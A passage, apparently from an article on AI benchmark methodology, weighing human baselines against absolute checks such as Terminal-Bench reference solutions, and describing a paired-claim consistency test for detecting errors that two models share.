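A human baseline is easier to interpret, since most people have some idea of what a mid-career engineer can do in a day. But the result depends on whom the tester recruits, how much they are paid, how long they have and whether they use AI. METR's second trial lost developers who refused to work without AI, and anyone measuring unaided human performance today could have the same problem. A human baseline also wouldn't reveal a mistake that people and the models had both learned from the same textbooks.

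The remaining option is to run an absolute test alongside the comparison, using answers the tester already knows. In Terminal-Bench, each task comes with a reference solution that should always pass. If it fails, something is wrong with the task, whatever the agents' scores. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check to find tasks that had broken since release, because their cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which ones had. The check misses tests that accept the reference solution but reject other valid ones. The reference solution can also be wrong, as reviewers found for one task when the researchers tried their method on another set of tasks.

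An absolute score is affected by every disturbance that the shared path would have cancelled, such as a strict judge or a slow server. It also depends on arbitrary choices in the set-up, such as the time limit. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench ended because the agent ran out of time, so a longer limit would have raised scores again.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for an answer key when nobody knows the right answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11 per cent were. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because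 those answers are consistent.
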